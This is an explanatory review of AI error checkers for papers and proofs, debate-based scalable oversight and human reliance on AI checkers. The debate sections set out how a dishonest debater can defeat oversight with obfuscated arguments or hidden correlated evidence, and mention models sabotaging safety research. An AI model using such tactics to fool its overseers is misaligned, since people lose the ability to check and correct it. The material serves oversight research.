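Combining different models helped more than reasoning did. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but the seven general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100. They still often missed the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would together have missed fewer than one in 100, instead of nine. Combining models also creates a lot to read, because one review from each comes to more than 200 comments per paper before anyone removes duplicates.

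Adding two commercial review tools brought the number of errors caught to 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which checkers also struggled with in the previous section. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures and exclusions. No system pointed out that, without those statements, the authors might have tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

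### Tools and cited papers

Some errors in a paper are hard to find by thinking about the paper alone. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Most altered copies had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. The errors came in three grades of subtlety. A subtle error in the mathematics might reverse the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one might give a quantity impossible units.

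The table shows the share of errors that four systems caught in the astrophysics papers. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, used Claude Opus 4.7 here. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies and must use algebra software, run code for numerical checks, and read the cited papers.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
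|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Each category has about 45 errors, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The one large difference is in citations. A paper that misquotes another paper's result can still be internally consistent, so a checker needs the other paper to find the mistake. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but was not required to, and it did little better than the models without tools.

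On the machine-learning papers, Skepthical caught 53% of the citation errors, and the best systems without enforced retrieval caught 58–60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know machine-learning literature better. If so, the models could recall the cited papers' findings, and reading those papers added little.

Detailed instructions helped some models catch more errors. When asked in one sentence to write a referee's report on an astrophysics paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the errors. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, it caught 37%. GPT-5.5 caught about 61% with either prompt, perhaps because it made most of those checks unprompted.

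Unlike Litvak, the researchers also had every system review clean copies of the papers, then checked the problems it reported. False-positive rates were below 10% for most systems, and comments on mathematics were the main source. Catch rates generally rose with the severity of the error, so the averages in the table overstate how well the systems find subtle errors.

### From planted errors to real ones

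The best published catch rate depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Subject | Planted errors per paper | Best system | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* | Research papers | 1 false claim | GPT-5, with ten guesses | 39% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 4 | Skepthical | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 4 | GPT-5.5 | 81% |
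| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Policy evaluation | 1 | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |

Some studies tested newer models, which explains part of the spread in catch rates, but not all of it. The best models caught about 83% of the planted errors in policy papers by February 2026, but a month later, none of the models that Litvak ran caught more than 60% of the errors in the psychology papers. The number of guesses matters too. *FLAWS* allowed ten, and *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports each catch rate with the number of problems a checker could list, because a longer list is more likely to include the right one.

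Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. A checker that catches 90% of miscalculations and 10% of omissions would catch 50% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 26% in papers with four omissions for every miscalculation. Litvak suggests estimating the real mix by dividing the number of errors found of each type by the catch rate for that type. A type with a 10% catch rate would then be ten times as common as it appears. This method cannot estimate how common errors are if no system catches them.

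A more direct test uses errors that led to corrections or retractions. In 2025, researchers collected 91 such errors from 83 published papers. OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21% of them, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among the 91. The 6% probably understates o3's precision, because a paper can contain real errors that never led to a correction. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of the planted errors in policy papers, so real errors may be harder to find, although the two tests also differ in subject and format.

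*To Err Is Human* (2025) avoids that problem by having experts judge the reported errors. Its checker, based on GPT-5, examined published machine-learning papers, and the experts confirmed 83.2% of 316 reported mistakes. That precision is high enough to make the reports worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. It would also be lower on papers with fewer mistakes.

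Economists often publish the data and code behind a paper, which lets a checker rerun the calculations. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a model do this for 4,452 papers. It reported discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%, counting those in appendices. A discrepancy may be trivial or the model's own mistake. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article from The Economist about a smaller study in which AI reproduced 48 social-science papers from their raw data and a description of the method. Problems with the AI's work caused about as many of the discrepancies as problems with the original work did. With better models, a larger share of the problems was in the original papers.

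The same article reports that an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 APE papers, and severe errors in 842. The checking company Refine reviewed 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models and a human reviewer, who looked for serious errors, reported 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The Economist cautions that the two exercises are not directly comparable. Both show that a raw count of reported problems reveals little about a paper, since almost any paper will have some.

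### Grading proofs step by step

A proof has no final answer for the checker to compare with its own. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well checkers work without one. It uses open-ended problems from recent mathematical Olympiads, with solutions written by leading models, whose mistakes are more likely to be subtle. People labelled each step as right or wrong, which gives more detail than the single score for a whole proof that DeepSeekMath-V2's checker learned to predict.

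The labelling is strict: a step that depends on an earlier error counts as wrong. Suppose a 20-step proof goes wrong at step 12 and every later step depends on that one. All nine steps from 12 to 20 are then labelled wrong. A checker that accepts step 12 and judges each later step only by whether it follows from the one before will miss all nine, but one that rejects step 12 can catch the other eight by tracing which steps depend on it. The first error in a proof therefore weighs heavily on the score, and the effect is greatest for long proofs with early errors.

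The rule suits competitions, where one error can invalidate a solution. It suits research papers less well, because many mistakes in published proofs are easy to repair.

### Mistakes in published mathematics

Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports that the AI found mistakes in five of them, and that all five were real. One was in a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, where a proof misdescribed a property of certain functions. This record is impressive, but five reports are few enough that the true precision could be only about 50%.

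In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a larger study that looked for theorems that are false as stated. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from recent preprints and searched for a counterexample to each. A further stage verified the counterexamples and classified them by severity.

| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
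|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The wording fails, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Counterexamples are well suited to exposing errors in papers and proofs, because checking one is usually far easier than finding it. But if a theorem is true and its proof is wrong, no counterexample to the theorem exists, so this method misses the error.

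The model found some kind of counterexample in almost two-thirds of the earlier papers but a major error in only 6%. An overseer who received every report would spend most of their time on loose wording and small mistakes, so judging how much an error matters is as important as detecting it.

Major errors became rarer in the later papers. The 1.5% represents only two papers, but the earlier rate would have produced about eight, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed the errors it found. Alternatively, more of the newer papers may contain AI-written arguments, where errors may be harder for a model to spot. This second explanation would be bad for oversight, and it fits the earlier finding that checkers miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the solution. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell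 from the error rates alone.

In economic theory, where papers also consist largely of proofs, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI made it easier to test a suspected flaw but could not yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one, according to the article that Cowen quotes.

### What a formal proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Neither plausible wording nor length affects the check. Checking a Lean proof therefore takes no judgement, though a model may need to reason at length to write one.

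This removes the need to search for a false step, but the formal statement may still not match what its author meant. Lean would accept a proof that (60 + 40) / 2 = 50. The mistake in the van solution was to treat that number as the van's average speed, and a person or model could make the same mistake when translating the problem into Lean.

Small technical choices can also change a statement's meaning. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0. The rule (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* holds in ordinary arithmetic but fails here, because (2 − 3) + 3 gives 3. Someone who accidentally used this subtraction when writing a conjecture in Lean could receive a valid disproof of a statement that no mathematician had proposed.

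The research organisation Epoch AI makes the same reservation about its own benchmark of 68 mathematical problems. A solution that passes Lean's checks can be trusted as long as the formal statement of the problem is right. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI used AI to formalise the other 18. Those statements are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch AI acknowledges that some may contain errors.

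In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). These counts include only errors that readers found in those first few days.

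About 156 of the 372 results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that match takes much less work than checking the proofs, because a statement may take a few lines where its proof takes thousands. But the reviewer also has to read the definitions that the statement relies on, and a subtly wrong definition can look as natural as a subtly false step.

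## One false sub-claim among many: debate and long arguments

A checker that judges one step at a time and wrongly flags 2% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 64% of sound 50-step arguments, if its mistakes are independent. Checking long arguments therefore requires a much lower false alarm rate per step.

| False alarm rate per step | Sound 10-step arguments flagged | Sound 50-step arguments flagged | Sound 500-step arguments flagged |
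|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Suppose the first checker also catches 80% of false steps. Its informedness is 0.78 on single steps but only 0.29 on whole 50-step arguments, because it flags something in 93% of arguments with one false step and in 64% of arguments with none.

False alarms affect fewer sound arguments when they cluster. If they all come from the 10% of arguments with unfamiliar notation, where the checker flags a fifth of the steps, the average is still 2% per step, but only about 10% of sound arguments get a flag. GPT-OSS 20B's false alarms clustered in the equation solutions that took valid detours.

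But a second check that stumbles over the same notation would only repeat those false alarms.

### Following one branch of an argument

Recursive debate tries to avoid checking every step. One debater splits an argument into a few sub-claims, and the other picks the one it believes is false. The first debater then splits that sub-claim, and they continue until they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to check directly. If each split halves the argument, ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one. The judge rules only on that step, so its false alarms do not accumulate across steps.

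*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large software change. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function's steps, and the critic disputes a single library call. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number.

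The method works if the critic can tell at each split which branch contains the flaw. The theory behind the original 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always tell.

### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an obfuscated argument, with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

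The standard example uses a number that is hard to factor. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If 91 were prime, for instance, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal that its factors are 7 and 13.

A dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains none. The honest debater can run a quick primality test to show that at least one of these assertions is false. But to identify a false one, it would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

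Suppose there are 100 ranges and only one contains a factor the debaters need to find. Each sub-claim then looks 99% likely to be true. If the honest debater challenges one at random, it loses 99 times in 100. If a judge with the error rates from the start of this section flagged a randomly chosen sub-claim, the flag would be right only 29% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring itself to defeat a debate, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a search nobody can complete. They worry more about their physics examples. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they were studying.

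They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is false, the first is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because *F* is false. The debater can defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way. Seven rounds of splitting give 128 assertions. One is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true can't tell which one.

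An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. It too may be long, and one error may be enough to invalidate it. The dishonest side can then say that it probably contains a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic would say of an obfuscated argument. Any step the judge checks is certain to be true in the honest argument and 99% likely to be true in the obfuscated one.

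Checking nearly all the steps would distinguish the two, but as Barnes and Christiano point out, anyone who can do that doesn't need a debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full for a checker to read, but then false alarms would accumulate again.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the critic has to do. Instead of finding the flaw, it only has to give reasonable probabilities. They call the two players the prover and the estimator, and a debate runs as follows:

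1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
5. The protocol draws a random set of true and false sub-claims from those probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case.
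6. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
7. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 6.
8. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and that judgement replaces the random draw.

The prover's reward in each round is:

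reward = stake × call × (result − estimator's probability)

The call is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The estimator receives the opposite of the prover's reward. The stakes rise each round, and the prover also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how much the estimator agrees with its answer.

For the hard-to-factor number, the estimator runs the quick test and gives "this number is prime" a probability of zero. The prover splits the possible factors into two ranges. The estimator gives each range a 50% chance of containing no factors, and its estimates assume that exactly one range contains none, which is consistent with its first answer. The prover then picks a range and splits it, and the estimator gives each half a 75% chance of containing no factors. After seven rounds, the estimator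 gives the chosen sub-claim a probability of 127/128.

Suppose the judge checks that sub-claim, and the prover has called the probability too low. The prover gains 1/128 in 127 of 128 cases and loses 127/128 in the other, so its expected gain is zero. It can't do better with any other call unless it knows where the factor is. The estimator can therefore deny the prover an expected gain without locating the flaw.

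An honest prover can win because a dishonest estimator cannot stay consistent. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 20%. If it gives high probabilities to the sub-claims supporting that claim, the random draw will usually make the claim true, and the prover gains. If it gives them low probabilities, the prover moves on to the sub-claim with the worst estimate, and the human judge eventually exposes the error. Because the stakes rise, the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

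The argument depends on the prover and the estimator having the same know-how. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asks what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replies that the result would not hold if the prover were stronger than the estimator or very different from it. This is a serious limit because checkers already miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the solution.

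### Which arguments the protocol can accept

An honest prover also needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. The paper calls an argument *ρ*-stable if it meets this condition at every split:

if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the claim above them changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong at most 20% of the time. For a proof that needs all of its 100 sub-claims, *ρ* is 100. If each has a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion could be false every time.

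A dishonest estimator can exploit that. Given a correct 100-step proof, it assigns each step a 99% probability of being correct, claims that exactly one is false, and rejects the conclusion. The honest prover can show only that each estimate is off by one percentage point. An honest estimator would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. The protocol may therefore reject a correct answer even when both players know it is correct.

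The main theorem has two parts. With *d* rounds of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument whose sub-claims it can all answer correctly receives, on average:

payoff ≥ 1 / *ρ*^(*d*+1)

Against any prover, honest or not, some estimator with somewhat more computing power can hold the average payoff to:

payoff ≤ (share of questions the prover answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

Here *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. On average over many questions, a prover therefore earns the most by answering correctly, but a dishonest prover may still win a particular debate.

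Whether the protocol is useful in training depends on *ρ*, because the number of debates needed to get a clear signal grows as *ρ*^*d*. If an argument has 128 sub-claims that must all be true, and the debate splits them in half in each of seven rounds, *ρ* is 2 and 2⁷ is 128, which is no better than challenging sub-claims at random. If each claim instead requires a majority of its nine sub-claims to be true, a three-round argument has 729 sub-claims at the bottom level, but *ρ* is 9/5 and 1.8³ is about 6.

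However, the paper's limit on the estimator's computation rises more than eightfold with each sub-claim added to a split. For nine sub-claims, that part of the formula alone exceeds a billion. The most robust arguments spread their support over many sub-claims, so the guarantee requires the most computation for them.

The conditions also have to hold for almost every question. To guarantee that the prover is right on more than 95% of questions, the nine-way argument must be stable on all but about one question in 1,000, and the chain of 128 must be stable on all but about one in 26,000.

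Finally, the proof constructs its estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but does not show whether training would produce one.

The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error.

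### When pieces of evidence share a source

The 2025 version showed how to build stable arguments by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens if the pieces only look independent. Suppose each of nine pieces is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.09% of cases. If all nine rely on the same flawed source, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases. A judge who examines the pieces one at a time sees the same 10% error rate in both situations.

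Weaker dependence also limits what more evidence can add. For *n* pieces whose errors have a correlation of *c* with one another:

equivalent number of independent pieces = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*]

With a correlation of 0.01, this never exceeds 100, however many pieces the prover supplies. A small correlation like that would be hard to detect, and a dishonest prover chooses where to hide it. The 2025 paper had already named confirming independence as an open problem, as the post acknowledges.

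The 2026 revision drops the majority-vote construction, and its new definition of stability allows for errors that occur together. For the nine pieces, the definition guarantees that a 10% error rate in each will mislead the majority at most 18% of the time. This guarantee is weaker, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent.

A blind spot in the human judge is a different problem, because the protocol treats the judge's final ruling as the truth. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asks what would happen if people always rated pleasant-sounding claims as probable. Irving agrees that such systematic errors can break the method before the debate's rules come into play, and calls this a big issue.

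### An attempt to train the two players

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the protocol. They used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned after every batch of debates by reducing its squared error:

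penalty = (truth − estimated probability)²

Reinforcement learning updated the prover after every fifth batch. Neither the prover nor the estimator improved much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

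Guan and Hou conclude that a game that rewards honesty in theory doesn't ensure that models learn it in practice, and they attribute this to a structural mismatch rather than to small models. Their experiment can't rule out model size as the cause, because the game requires splitting a claim into relevant parts, which their model couldn't do and a stronger one might. They also say that the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed.

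The debates were short and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test the protocol's resistance to obfuscation. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol. The results do show several ordinary problems that need solving first, such as noisy verdicts from the judge and poor splitting of claims.

### Laborious flaws and intractable ones

A flaw is laborious to find if a checker could locate it with a realistic amount of extra work. Checking 50 steps takes about 50 times as long as checking one, but a model that reasons at length can do it. Such a model can also factor 8,051 by trying primes in order until it reaches 83, the twenty-third prime, while a model that has to answer immediately would probably guess.

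A flaw is intractable if no realistic amount of work would find it. Factoring a number by trying primes in order takes about ten times as much work for every two digits added to the number. A model that doubles its reasoning can try twice as many primes, which makes no practical difference when the factors have 300 digits. Faster methods exist, but no known method is fast enough. Finding such a flaw would take a better method or a hint about where to look.

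Extended reasoning should therefore raise the catch rate for laborious flaws and leave it almost unchanged for intractable ones. The experiments in the earlier sections barely test detection of intractable flaws. When experts mark natural errors, the test set includes only errors they managed to find. Researchers could plant intractable errors, since they would know where the errors were, but they have mostly planted ones that a careful reader could find. So high catch rates on these tests are not evidence that intractable flaws are rare.

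Reasoning could still help when finding the flaw itself is infeasible. In the factoring example, the estimator needs to run the quick test, recognise that the prover's ranges don't answer it, and spread its doubt sensibly over them. These steps are all feasible, and reasoning may help with them. But the estimator must also tell 99% from 99.9%, and reasoning may make this harder. In the experiments by Chegini and colleagues, it pushed models' scores towards 0 and 1 whether or not the verdicts were right.

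### How often do real arguments hide their flaws?

Barnes and Christiano expected the problem to matter because they believed many important decisions can't be justified by an argument short or robust enough for debate to verify. An expert may know an answer from long experience, while the only argument a layperson could follow is enormous and depends on every step.

Beth Barnes returned to the question in the 2025 discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praised the paper's mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem. The protocol stays safe by rejecting fragile arguments. In her view, that was never in doubt, because a judge can always ignore any argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this and still accept the honest arguments that look the same.

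She saw two reasons for hope. First, the problem may seldom arise in practice. Her recipe may not work for every false claim, and honest debaters may usually have a short, robust argument. The debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Second, someone may design a protocol for identifying when the debaters would know where to look for the flaw. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is plausible, but they have no such intuition about which range contains a number's factor.

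Jacob Pfau, a researcher who works on debate, was more optimistic. He argued that the new result should significantly change the views of most people who knew of the problem, and that language models already seem to transfer skills from checkable tasks to less checkable ones. To test how often robust arguments exist, he proposed debating questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof, so the honest side would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

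Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that arguments may divide roughly by field. Empirical science and law often combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, so a few errors do little harm. A mathematical proof can fail at any step, so they propose requiring a Lean proof for sub-claims of that kind. Many arguments that matter to oversight probably fall between the two. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer putting all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is almost certainly full of bugs, but its author and reviewers may not know where they are. A good set of tests would expose many of the bugs, but some would be laborious to find.

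Nobody has measured how common each kind of flaw is. Irving wrote that experiments since 2020 had been too small to detect obfuscation, and that he hoped for data sets designed for that purpose. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case. She also argued that researchers should test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, not only whether it beats another method by a statistically significant margin.

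Irving also debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began with the view that current human institutions cannot align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Measuring how common obfuscated arguments are would not settle that dispute, because Yudkowsky could still expect oversight to fail for other reasons even if they were rare. If they were common, though, Irving's approach would fail on many of the questions it is meant to answer.

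The count matters more directly to a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. A safety case based on debate would argue that training rewarded honest answers more than dishonest ones, so the system learned to give them. This requires that obfuscation doesn't increase a debater's reward, that the models tried the strategies that would have earned higher reward during training, and that human judges make few systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer their protocol as one component of such a case, and say that the existing sketch of the case has many more gaps to fill.

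### Debate with current models

Experiments with current models test the more modest idea that a weak judge does better when a strong critic has examined the solution. The usual comparison is with consultancy, where a single strong model gives an answer and argues for it.

In early experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found little benefit from debate. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B served as debaters, and smaller models from the same families served as judges. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the proposed solutions, without any arguments, did as well or better in nearly every case.

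Much of the damage came from cases where both debaters were wrong. On one coding test with two competing solutions, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no arguments, 39% with consultancy and 90% with debate. It seems to have judged as if one of two confident opponents had to be right. When both were wrong, it was correct in 62% of cases with consultancy and 11% with debate.

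The team then changed the format. In the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), one model proposes a solution, and a critic reasons about it and decides for itself whether to agree. The two may then exchange rebuttals, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of one F1 score that treats correct solutions as positive and another that treats wrong ones as positive. The last column, calculated from the published figures, compares full debate with full consultancy.

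| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Full consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate | Change in informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +0.28 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +0.26 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +0.13 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +0.12 |
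| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +0.05 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +0.29 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +0.02 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.01 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, and chance could explain the differences in the other three. The judges rejected more wrong solutions without rejecting more correct ones. In one of the five, the gpt-oss judge in mathematics did just as well when it saw only the solution, so debate merely avoided the harm that the consultant's speeches did. In the other four, debate beat both consultancy and showing the judge only the solution.

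The critics helped by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. The weaker judges could not use this help. They tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it, and when they did test it, they made basic arithmetic mistakes.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. Across the eight rows, full debate scored between 0.050 below and 0.019 above the version with only the critic's opening. Any benefit from the critic therefore comes from its initial reasoning about the solution. Extending that reasoning might help more than adding rounds of argument, although the experiment did not vary how long the critic reasoned.

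Dependence on the critic also hurts the judge when the critic is wrong. When Qwen3.5-122B was paired with the 35B judge, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss models, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critics' verdicts. But part of the drop is probably due to critics going wrong on harder questions, and a judge that only copied the critic would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, so these judges did some checking of their own. Still, when a critic misses a subtly false step, the judge will often miss it too, especially as each pair came from the same family of models and may share blind spots.

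A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this is not adversarial debate. Because the critic was free to agree, the commenter thought the set-up looked more like an elaborate grader, and said scalable oversight needs to be tested against models that argue for false answers. The commenter also warned that debate can get higher F1 scores than consultancy merely because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree.

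Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results as informedness, and all five gains remained. They accepted the description of the format and plan to train models with it, as well as with a version in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the cooperative version, the two models would receive opposite rewards when they disagree and nothing when they agree on a correct solution, and both would be penalized if they agreed on a wrong one. This penalty would discourage a critic from approving a bad solution to avoid an argument.

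Until someone runs that training, the results apply only to honest attempts at a solution, whose flaws are probably of the laborious kind. Deliberate flaws may be harder to detect. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) asked models to spot subtly sabotaged AI safety research and found that debate gave little or no benefit over a judge working alone.

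## People who rely on an AI checker

A person usually reads an AI checker's verdict before deciding whether to publish a paper, merge a code change or reward an answer. Suppose a reader working alone catches 30 of 100 errors, and a checker catches 80. Together they would catch 86 if the reader still caught 30% of the errors the checker missed, but at most 80 if the reader stopped looking whenever the checker approved a claim.

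### Fewer corrections at similar accuracy

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The raters judged, for example, whether a robot should carry out a plan, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

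Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. In a third condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into sub-questions and answered the ones it was confident about.

Working alone, the raters were right on 62.5% of questions, compared with 61.7% when they had Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% when they had Gemini's sub-questions. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% alone to 20.6% with its help. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how their overall accuracy with Sonnet could stay nearly the same despite this drop.

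| Per 1,000 questions | Right answers alone | Right answers with that model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347) | 127 | 71 |
| All | 625 | 617 |
| Gemini right (634) | 493 | 565 |
| Gemini wrong (366) | 132 | 80 |
| All | 625 | 645 |

With Sonnet's help, raters gave 48 more correct answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so their total hardly changed. The drop where Sonnet was wrong matters more for oversight, because a person who is right only when the model is right cannot correct its mistakes.

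Sonnet's help raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points where Sonnet was right and lowered it by 16.1 where it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a better model, its help would raise overall accuracy as long as it was wrong on fewer than 31% of questions (7.3 / 23.4), but people would still catch fewer of its errors than they would alone.

The raters also rejected fewer of the detailed unsafe plans for a household robot when an AI helped them. They rejected 89.7% working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. However, they also accepted more of the safe plans when they had help.

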